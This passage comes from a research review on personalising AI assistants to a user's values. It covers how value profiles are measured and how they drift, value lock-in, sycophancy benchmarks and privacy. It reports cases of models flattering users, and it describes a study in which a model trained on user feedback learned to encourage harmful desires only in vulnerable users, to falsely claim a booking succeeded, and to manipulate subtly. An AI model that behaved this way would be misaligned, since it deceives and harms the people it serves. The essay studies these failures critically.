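| Stranger's feedback | – | Another participant's |

The versions based on strangers' values matter as much as the others. If the parent likes advice based on their own values no more than advice based on a stranger's, the profile has added nothing personal, however good the replies are. The strangers' priorities should be clearly different from the parent's, since many people's profiles are alike.

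Each method should get the same amount of the participant's time. People could compare perhaps twenty pairs of short replies in the few minutes the questionnaire takes. A second round could allow half an hour of comparisons, because learning from feedback can keep improving with more data, while a completed questionnaire provides no more. The replies in each pair should express different values so that people's choices can reveal their priorities, and some pairs should concern work and family. All six versions should write replies of the same length, which is safer than correcting for length afterwards.

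Participants would bring both ordinary requests and a real decision they are facing. The researchers should report the results for each separately. Conflicts between values are rare in everyday use, so an average over ordinary requests could hide a large benefit for someone like the parent deciding about a promotion, while results from dilemmas alone would make value profiles look more useful than they are for most conversations.

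The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about this many comparisons:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the distance from an even split. If 53 per cent of people prefer one version to another, d is 0.03 and about 2,200 comparisons are needed, close to the number of trials in PRISM-X. A 51 per cent preference, like the one Kirk and colleagues estimated between individual and pooled tuning, requires 19,600. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, which raises both numbers. A developer might reasonably decide that a 51 per cent preference is too small to be worth detecting.

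Participants choosing on the day would also favour flattering replies, as they did in PRISM-X. The researchers could include a question that describes a plan with an obvious mistake, and check which versions point it out. They could also contact participants three months later to ask whether they took the advice and would want the same kind again. By then, the parent would have spent a few months in the new job, or at home in the evenings, and might judge the six replies differently.

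## Whether a profile is accurate and stays accurate

If the parent judges the same advice differently three months later, the parent's priorities may have changed, or the profile may have been wrong from the start. These are hard to tell apart because nobody can check a profile directly against a person's true values. Researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether a person's survey answers are consistent with one another and with what the person does.

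### How exact a score is

The usual check on a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to items about the same value agree. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues gave the Polish version of the PVQ to 703 people in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019). Alpha averaged 0.74 across the nineteen values and ranged from 0.52 for personal security to 0.86 for concern for nature. It was 0.76 for caring and 0.78 for achievement.

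Those figures are good enough for comparing groups, but an assistant uses one person's scores. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of people's scores multiplied by √(1 − alpha). If that standard deviation is 0.8 points, a plausible figure, the error is about 0.4 points each for caring and achievement, and 0.54 for the difference between them. For a parent who scores +0.9 on caring and +0.4 on achievement, the probability that caring really comes first is roughly 82 per cent. For a parent who scores +0.9 and +0.8, it is only 57 per cent, little better than guessing.

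### Whether values predict conduct

Skimina and colleagues also asked people how often they had done each of 209 everyday activities in the past year, then correlated the answers with their values. Most of the correlations were weak. Among the strongest were those between tradition and listening to religious programmes (0.37) and between independent thinking and buying books (0.32). Reading comics to a child correlated at 0.02 with caring and −0.16 with achievement, but only 30 per cent of the sample had children, so the answers partly reflect who had a child to read to.

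Combining the ten acts most closely linked to each value raised the correlations to between 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.32. At that average, about 60 of every 100 people who score above the median on a value will also be above the median on the related acts, compared with 50 if there were no link. The researchers picked the ten acts from the same data, which inflates the correlations somewhat. But the list of acts was not designed to express values, and a more suitable list might have produced higher correlations.

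Other research has found links of similar strength. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, which pooled seven results, found a correlation of 0.27 between environmental values and saving energy or intending to. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* warns that even modest correlations may be too high, because people who report both their values and their general habits may be describing the same self-image twice. The PVQ itself is probably not the cause of the weak links, since it predicted all three types of behaviour tested in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* better than two rival measures did.

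Values can play a part in a decision even when they correlate only weakly with it. Skimina and colleagues discuss acts that express one value for some people and an opposing value for others. If one parent takes a promotion for the status and another takes it for their children's sake, the two would cancel out in the average, even though both acted on their values. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* argues that a value guides an act only if the person sees the act as expressing it.

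The weak link between people's values and their behaviour also limits how accurately a system can infer a value profile from what they do.

### How long values last

Psychologists generally expect people's values to be fairly stable in adulthood. But *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses data that followed people in Germany for up to 18 years, calls the earlier evidence scarce and largely inconclusive. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that followed the same adults lasted between three months and three years, and many used convenience samples.

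Older people tend to put more weight on conservation and self-transcendence, and less on self-enhancement and openness to change. A single survey can't show whether this comes from ageing or from having grown up at a different time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, lists three sources of change that Schwartz has proposed for adults: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. Life events matter most for an assistant because people often want advice when they happen.

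A population's average values could also stay stable while individuals' values change. If one parent comes to care more about work and another less, the average stays the same but both profiles are out of date. The PRISM participants who still endorsed their written instructions after nearly two years offer some reassurance, but those instructions weren't about broad values.

### Inferring values from conversation

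Yun and colleagues measured how well the values their model inferred from a month of chats matched participants' PVQ answers. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, spent about three hours in total talking to a chatbot called Day. The researchers had instructed Day to act like a curious friend, and their instructions didn't mention values.

The model gave the same answer to a PVQ item as the person 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. The overall rank correlation between inferred and self-reported values was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate. But coming within one point is fairly easy on a six-point scale. Two people answering at random would do so 44 per cent of the time, and a model that always answered 5 would do so whenever the person answered 4, 5 or 6.

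Yun and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. These are the results for five of the values:

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence–caring | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction–thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power–resources | 49.2% | 0.11 |

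The average kappa for all nineteen values is only 0.25. For self-direction in thought, the model was usually close but did no better than chance, probably because both it and the participants gave high ratings almost every time. The model did comparatively well on the two values at the centre of the promotion question, but was much worse at judging how much someone cares about money.

The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. The researchers suspect it inherited this bias from its training data. Liscio and colleagues' models also leaned towards self-direction. An assistant might therefore attribute its own leanings to the user.

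Other errors came from what people happened to talk about. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another had mentioned a cheap kebab, and the model inferred from this that he didn't care about being wealthy. For the same reason, a parent who uses an assistant only for work could get a profile that leaves out their children.

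### Why a convincing portrait can be wrong

Participants compared a chart of their survey answers with a chart of the values the AI had inferred, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart. One of them had misread several survey questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. The survey is therefore an imperfect standard, and the AI may have been right in some cases where the two disagreed.

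By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that their own charts were accurate, because the model had also explained its answers, and the explanations could change people's minds. The model had missed one man's concern for national security, but when he read its explanation that he never really thought about the subject, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, describe participants who revised their view of themselves on the spot, and call this automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's judgement. If people change their self-image to match a chart, they agree with it more even though it is no more accurate.

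General statements can also feel personal. In another part of the study, a model answered questions in the participant's voice, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them from 0 to 100. Answers based on their chats scored 77, compared with 73 for answers based only on their nineteen survey scores. Answers based on random values still scored 51, partly because participants found them pleasant and vague enough to suit almost anyone.

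The study also didn't compare participants' charts with those of other participants. The blind comparisons used the survey chart and charts of opposite values, and a chart can easily beat its opposite by describing what most people in their twenties care about.

### How an assistant could hold someone to old values

Suppose the profile was right when the assistant built it, but the children have since left home. An assistant that still stresses evenings with the family would give outdated advice, and it might also slow the parent's own adjustment. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this effect, which they call value lock-in. Leaving out the influence of friends and small random changes, it has two rules:

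M ← (1 − λ)M + λV

V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

V is what the person values now, M is the assistant's record of those values, and E is the set of values that would best suit the person's circumstances. In the first rule, M moves towards V at a learning rate of λ. In the second, the assistant pulls V towards M with strength α, while experience pulls V towards E with strength w. A record based on the person's past values therefore slows their move towards E.

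If circumstances change steadily, the person's values always lag behind, and the assistant multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ. The table gives this multiplier and the time the person takes to get halfway to new values after one sudden change. Both follow from the equations for one user, with w set to 0.05 as in the paper's simulations.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Steps to get halfway after a sudden change | Lag behind steady change |
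|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2× |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 2× |

Faster updating removes most of the delay but can't remove all of it, because the record changes only after the person does. The researchers' simulations of 1,000 people gave similar results, with recovery times rising sharply when influence was strong and learning was slow. People in the model also kept using the assistant when their values no longer fitted their circumstances. They would have stopped if it no longer matched them, but it still matched their outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

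The model shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is. A step has no fixed length in days, and the strength of the assistant's influence, α, is assumed rather than measured. If real assistants barely affect what people value, α is close to zero and the problem almost disappears. The model also assumes that some set of values suits a person's circumstances best. That makes sense for a parent whose children have moved out, but less so for someone who holds on to an unpopular principle.

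Tomašev and colleagues caution that fast updating could make the system swing back and forth. Their equations leave out another difficulty by assuming that the assistant observes the person's values without error. A real assistant sees noisy signs, such as an angry message after a bad day at work. If each sign contains random error, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the error in the record about two and a half times as large. The assistant would notice sooner that the parent had changed, but it would also be more likely to mistake a bad week for new priorities.

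The researchers propose that the assistant reduce its influence and learn faster when the person's values fit their circumstances poorly. But the assistant would need to know which values suit the parent's new life, and it could be wrong about that too.

### Changes that the user never states

Updating quickly helps only if the assistant notices that something has changed. Models usually notice when the user says so, though small models can still return to the old preference. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users replaced one preference with another and later mentioned the old one as out of date. Qwen2.5-7B returned to the old preference 36.7 per cent of the time when this mention came close to the final question, compared with 14.8 per cent when it came earlier. GPT-4o never did. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed implied preferences less well than stated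 ones.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle preference changes that users only imply. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference. The model later has to pick the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

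The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Those scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. On average, models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate when a preference had changed, and 29.2 per cent of their wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. In a version with shorter histories and more recently expressed preferences, that share rose to 47.7 per cent.

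In a further test, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that mattered. They scored 27 and 58 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, so the models had often failed to work out what the conversations implied. Searching the history for relevant passages didn't help either. A message about a new job, for example, shares few words with a later question about how to handle criticism.

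However, an assistant shouldn't always assume that a life event has changed someone's preferences. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be inconsistency in how people rate things. An assistant that assumed large changes after every such event would therefore be wrong more than four times out of five. If the parent mentions that the youngest child has left for university, the assistant would do better to ask whether evenings at home still matter as much.

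### How each kind of profile goes out of date

| Profile | How it goes out of date | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire scores | They stay fixed from the day the person completes the survey | Retake the survey |
| Values inferred from conversation | Old remarks and passing moods remain, and the model misses changes the person never states | State the change or edit the entry |
| Model trained on feedback | Old ratings continue to count alongside new ones | Give new ratings, or have the developer discard or discount old ones |

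A questionnaire profile at least has a clear date, so an assistant could suggest retaking it once a year or after a major event. But the new scores would contain errors too. On the same assumptions as before, the parent's score for caring would have to change by about 1.1 points before anyone could be confident the change was real. Never retaking the survey would be worse. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, a fixed profile has a λ of zero, and with an influence of 0.1 the person would only ever move a third of the way to their new values.

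An inferred profile can update every day, but Yun and colleagues worry that a model will record a temporary state, such as stress before an exam, as a lasting trait. Quotations like those in Shang and colleagues' profiles would help more if they had dates, because the parent could then see that "anxious about money" came from one message in the month the boiler broke.

A model trained on feedback is the hardest to correct on purpose. If it gives every rating equal weight, a parent who has rated forty replies about conflicts between work and family must rate another forty before the new ratings count for half. With a moving average and a learning rate of 0.1, seven new ratings would be enough, but people rarely ask about such conflicts, so even seven could take years. The parent could ask the developer to delete the old ratings, but this would also erase what the assistant had learned about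 preferences that haven't changed, such as liking short replies.

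## Whether personalisation produces good advice or flattery

An accurate, up-to-date profile doesn't guarantee good advice, because an assistant can use the same information to work out what the parent would like to hear. Training on feedback can make a model sycophantic, since people often rate praise and agreement highly. A profile can have a similar effect without any training, since it gives the model opinions and a self-image to confirm.

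### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If a parent had announced after a bad day that they were resigning to take a new job, the model might have praised the decision when they needed a reminder to read the contract.

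OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". That signal had helped to keep sycophancy in check, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Users' approval also helped to hide the problem before the launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users in trials that compared it with the old version liked it, and the company went ahead.

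This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The ratings were also pooled across users. A system that learned from one parent's feedback could stop flattering if the parent disliked it, or flatter more than a pooled model would if the parent rewarded it. In PRISM-X, the individually tuned assistant was the most sycophantic of the four.

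In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation features so that users could control the model's behaviour. In a later post on 2 May, OpenAI also admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

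### Flattering only the people who reward it

An earlier simulation suggests how feedback could do harm that average results wouldn't reveal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as wanting to return to drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the desire.

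Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. It told the two groups apart by hints in their background, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. The model learned to do this because treating the groups differently earned it more reward, although nobody had designed it to personalise its replies.

This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Checking conversations at random would not be much more reliable. If 2 per cent of users were affected, a random sample of 100 users would miss all of them about 13 per cent of the time.

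Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do but doesn't measure how many real people give them. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are all small and old by the standards of late 2026. They expect a separate model for each user to make the problem worse. This seems plausible because such a model would no longer need hints to identify its user.

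### Memory profiles and agreement

Profiles can make a model agree with users more, without further training. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". In each case, forum members had decided that the person describing the conflict was in the wrong.

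Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. GPT-4o labelled a reply sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
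|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini failed to mention any fault in about three-quarters of its replies when it had a memory profile, up from less than a third without one. Some of the forum's verdicts may be unfair, but that can't explain the increase, because the conflicts were the same each time.

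The content of the profiles seems to matter less than one might expect. Models that understood a student's personality better did not agree significantly more or less often. Adding conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate of agreement by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. If so, developers could remove much of the effect by rewording the instruction. GPT 5.1's results also show that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable, at least on this test.

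In a second test, the results did depend on how accurately the models inferred the students' views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible US government policies on subjects such as immigration and tax, and the students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. Chat history made no significant difference on average. But ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT when the model had inferred the student's views very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. An accurate profile could therefore tilt explanations towards the user's politics, even if it has little effect on whether the assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel.

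### Giving advice and holding a debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, separate two things usually grouped together as sycophancy. The first is emotional, and covers how warmly a reply validates the user's feelings and how much it hedges. The second concerns beliefs, and covers whether the model accepts the user's account of the problem and abandons its own position under pressure. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with traits such as age, job and personality, without saying how to use them. GPT-4o-mini then compared each personalised reply with one written without the description.

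The table shows how often the personalised reply scored higher, so 50 per cent means no difference:

| Measure | Open questions asking for advice | Conflicts where the user was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Attribution of responsibility | – | 50.3% |

Personalised advice was gentler but also more likely to challenge the user's framing of the question. A parent who asked how to stop feeling guilty about a promotion might hear that the guilt reflects something they care about. The models used the user's traits to offer a different explanation of the problem, as a good adviser might.

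Personal details made no consistent difference to whom the models blamed in conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. This may be because the models were not told to personalise, or because the personas were random and unrelated to the conflicts. Either explanation would mean that an assistant can know about a user without taking their side.

The results were different in debates, where the models first defended a position and a user then said only that they strongly disagreed. The replies that included a persona were more open to the user's view 72.6 per cent of the time. With one Qwen model, adding neutral text made no difference, but age, job and other demographic facts alone raised the figure to 83.5 per cent. Models also conceded more to personas who seemed to want validation.

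Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more accommodating when it acts as a peer. Their results fit that conclusion, but they didn't test both roles on the same task. The debates also differed from the advice in subject and in how the conversation began. Being more open to an opponent isn't always a fault, either.

### Two tests with worse results

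Two benchmarks from 2026 report much more sycophancy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored memories of a user's beliefs distort 18 models' answers to neutral questions. The median model failed on 97.8 per cent of the 200 cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, on 59 per cent.

Those figures come from a search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, not from ordinary conversations. The researchers also counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies failed. If failures were independent, a model that failed in 72 per cent of single replies would fail in 97.8 per cent of cases. A rate of 72 per cent is still high, and failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories contributed.

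*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PRISK. The researchers gave 13 models a user profile, a set of remembered conversations, both or neither. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 100 for resistance to sycophancy. Replies that drifted further towards the user's preferences scored lower. With a profile alone, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1 to 0.9. Memories alone usually lowered scores less. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8 per cent of the replies also reversed.

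The measure counts any movement towards the user's preferences as sycophancy. The researchers chose questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, so a reversal is a serious fault if the answer states facts. But on the promotion question, a parent who puts career first and a parent who puts family first should often get different recommendations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best replies might score very badly by this measure. Some models also scored only about 50 with no user information, so the judge was penalising something besides personalisation.

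OpenAI's models probably look so inconsistent because they were tested on different measures. GPT-5.1 was no less likely to point out a user's fault when it had a profile, while GPT-5.4, a later model, shifted a long way towards users' preferences, but a single model could show both behaviours.

PRISK also found that GPT-5.4 left out many more useful options when it was given a user's profile. For 100 open-ended advice questions, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to each of 50 invented users. GPT-5.4 included 87.4 per cent of these options without a profile and 34.2 per cent with one. The options that models left out also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. If the parent's profile mentioned young children, for example, a model might never suggest negotiating for the promotion with fewer nights away. The parent would then miss a useful option, even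 though nothing in the reply was flattering or false.

### Do people want advice that agrees with them?

Developers would have less reason to worry about flattery if users preferred to hear another view. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* seems to provide some evidence that they do. Its 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a 21-item version of the PVQ and then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three advisers. The study assumed that a participant's values favoured whichever option matched the higher of their two competing value scores.

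The paper illustrates the advisers with a parent who puts caring above achievement and is considering a promotion:

| What the adviser matched | Recommendation and reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the family time, because refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |
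| Reasons only | Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for them in the long run | 40% |

The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative view when it rests on values they share. The third adviser's lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 against the first adviser and 0.002 against the second). But the first two advisers made the same recommendation, so they competed for the same supporters, and together they won 60 per cent of the choices. Anyone who wanted to hear the opposite recommendation could pick only the third adviser.

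The design can't show whether that adviser won because of its reasons, since no adviser combined the opposite decision with reasons from the other value. Only the first two advisers made the same decision, and matching the participant's reasons made no detectable difference between them. That may be partly because the reasons were hard to tell apart. When annotators compared replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference in reasons at only 3 out of 5 on average.

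The "favoured" decision is also a guess, because nobody asked participants what they would do and values predict conduct only weakly. Suppose the scores identify the option a person prefers 60 per cent of the time, and everyone picks an adviser who agrees with them, choosing at random when two do. The three advisers would then get 30, 30 and 40 per cent, almost exactly the observed result. The data are therefore about equally consistent with people wanting agreement or wanting a challenge.

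Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Of the 95 people who explained their overall favourite, 31 said that it matched their own thinking, values or choices, which was the most common reason. Ten of those 31 had chosen the adviser that supposedly recommended the wrong decision for them. They may have meant that its reasons matched theirs, but some had probably just found an adviser that agreed with them.

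The third adviser's lead may also reflect flattery. About 88 per cent of participants ranked concern for others above self-advancement, so in half of the dilemmas this adviser usually told them to do the self-interested thing for an unselfish reason. Its lead seemed to be larger in those dilemmas. A parent who is tempted by the promotion but thinks of themselves as devoted might find "take it, for the children" the most flattering advice.

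Participants then said which adviser they would use for new tasks, without seeing what it would say. The preference for the third adviser disappeared, and many people wanted no adviser:

| Role | Chose no adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message to review | 27% |
| Let it act for them | 38% |

The first and last rows cover the same six tasks, such as apologising to a friend or choosing between job candidates, so the increase of 26 points isn't due to harder tasks. The drafting tasks were different, which makes the middle figure less comparable. Among the third of people whose competing values were furthest apart, 41 per cent refused help with drafting, compared with 16 per cent of the third whose values were closest together. A profile gives the clearest guidance about people in the first group, yet they seem to want an assistant's help least. All the choices were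 hypothetical, so people might behave differently with a real apology to write.

### Telling respect from flattery

Kelley and Riedl suggest that ideal personalisation would change an assistant's tone and leave its beliefs alone. That is a good rule for facts, but the parent's values should also affect how much weight the advice gives to each consideration. The line might run like this:

| Part of the reply | Respect for the parent's values | Flattery |
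|---|---|---|
| Facts | Gives the commute as 70 minutes each way, whatever the parent hopes | Calls the commute manageable because the parent wants the job |
| Weighing | Gives more space to evenings at home if caring comes first | Leaves the evenings out because the parent sounds keen |
| The parent's conduct | Says that accepting before telling the ex-partner was unfair | Says that the parent had every right to |
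| Tone | Is as blunt or gentle as the parent likes | Praises the parent's devotion where an answer should be |

Developers could test for the difference by asking the same question with the parent's profile, with the opposite profile and with none. The recommendation may change, but what the replies say about the commute should stay the same. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that a system could compare its reply with one written without context. But that comparison would detect only the flattery that the profile adds. Even without a profile, GPT 4.1 Mini missed the user's fault 73 per cent of the time, so its standard reply would be a poor benchmark for honesty.

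The difference between good advice and flattery is clearest when what a person wants now conflicts with what they care about. If the parent ranks caring first but asks for help to stop worrying about missed bedtimes, an assistant that respects their values would mention the conflict and might ask whether their priorities have changed. Used this way, a profile lets the assistant disagree with the parent on grounds the parent already accepts.

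Kelley and Riedl simulated 250 scenarios in which a user's immediate preference threatened a long-term goal. Over ten rounds of objections, a Qwen model increasingly gave in to the preference. Giving the model a description of the user made no significant difference, but it gave in more often when the objections drew on invented personal experience. A parent who writes "my own father was never home and I turned out fine" may therefore be more likely to sway an assistant than one who gives a general argument.

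### Remedies that researchers have tried

| Remedy | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model first consider whether it needs the user's information (Wang and colleagues, PRISK) | Resistance score rose from 20.3 to 48.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.4 to 21.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Still far below their scores without user information, 99.5 and 55.1 |
| Pass on only memories worded very similarly to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
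| Have another model select the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost no change in sycophancy | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| Mix safety examples into training on feedback (Williams and colleagues) | Little reduction in harm, even at 75% of the data | Better scores on safety tests, which could hide the problem |
| Remove harmful conversations from the feedback (Williams and colleagues) | Less harm in some settings | Subtler manipulation in others |

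The last remedy failed in one setting, where a booking tool didn't work and users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out the lies, it learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

Selecting only relevant memories helped keep models from bringing up unrelated facts about the user, but it did little to reduce sycophancy, probably because the memories that cause sycophancy are often relevant. A parent's belief that children adapt to anything bears directly on the promotion, so any sensible filter would let it through. The step that picks out relevant values in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system would have the same problem.

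A better approach may be to control how the model uses the information it receives. Pulipaka and colleagues had a program improve the model's prompt by trial and error. The resulting prompt had instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. None of the four other prompts they tried did better on both sycophancy and the use of helpful memories. In the parent's case, the model would treat "children adapt to anything" as the parent's belief and still mention what the new hours would mean for a five-year-old.

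## Privacy, consent and the use of profiles to persuade

Before an assistant can treat "children adapt to anything" as the parent's opinion, it has to store that opinion. An ex-partner's lawyer might like to see it, and so might a company that sells after-school care. Every method of personalising leaves a record that could reach people like these, but the records differ in how much they reveal and how far the parent controls them:

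| Record | What a leak would reveal | Can the parent read it? | Correct it? | Delete it? | Take it to another assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire scores | How much the parent cares about power, tradition and seventeen other values | Yes | By retaking the survey | Yes | Yes, if it uses the same list of values |
| Text profile | Facts and guesses about the parent, in plain words | Yes | Yes, but errors can return if the system keeps the data behind them | Yes, with the same risk | Yes |
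| Raw ratings | The conversations that the parent rated | Yes, though few people would | One at a time | Yes, but not from models already trained on them | Partly, since the new assistant must learn from them again |
| User embedding | Little on its own, more to someone who also has the model | No | Only through new ratings | Yes, but not the components shared with other users | No |

Raw ratings would probably do the most damage in a leak. A thumbs-up means little without the question and the reply, so a record of forty ratings also contains forty conversations, perhaps including one about custody. A questionnaire doesn't require any conversations, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value-based methods use only its nineteen scores. Those scores are still personal, since one shows how much the parent wants power over other people.

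Nobody can read the embedding directly, which makes it look like the safest option, but anyone who also had the model could place it before each of a hundred different questions and see how the replies changed. It is unclear how much this would reveal about a person's values, as opposed to a preference for short replies.

Learning from feedback doesn't keep values private either. Sorensen and colleagues' profiles show that a company holding only ratings could turn them into a readable profile at any time. Unlike a parent who fills in a values survey, one who only rates responses may not realise they are revealing their values.

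### What chats give away

People also reveal a lot without rating anything. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a single conversation without trick questions was enough to infer 15 of 21 personal attributes correctly, covering the person's background, finances and health. A typical conversation would give away less, but an assistant with a memory has many conversations to work from. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models could detect political views in forum posts on general subjects, though people may write differently in public than to an assistant.

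Companies already store some of this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who had used their legal right to obtain their data and then donated it. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the memories. ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked, although the search may have missed requests worded differently.

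Fifty-two per cent of the memories contained psychological information. One recorded that a user had "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", and an assistant might save something similar about the parent. Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information unless they ask. Yet 7 per cent of the memories contained the kinds of data that European law specially protects, most often about health, and 54 per cent of the participants had at least one such memory. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. Most of the memories (84 per cent) were grounded directly in what the user had written.

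Users can review and delete these memories, and increasingly they can move them. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes how the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and then pastes the result into Gemini. This makes it easier for people to leave a company. But if the old assistant wrongly recorded that the parent puts career first, that mistake moves to Gemini without the chats that might have exposed it.

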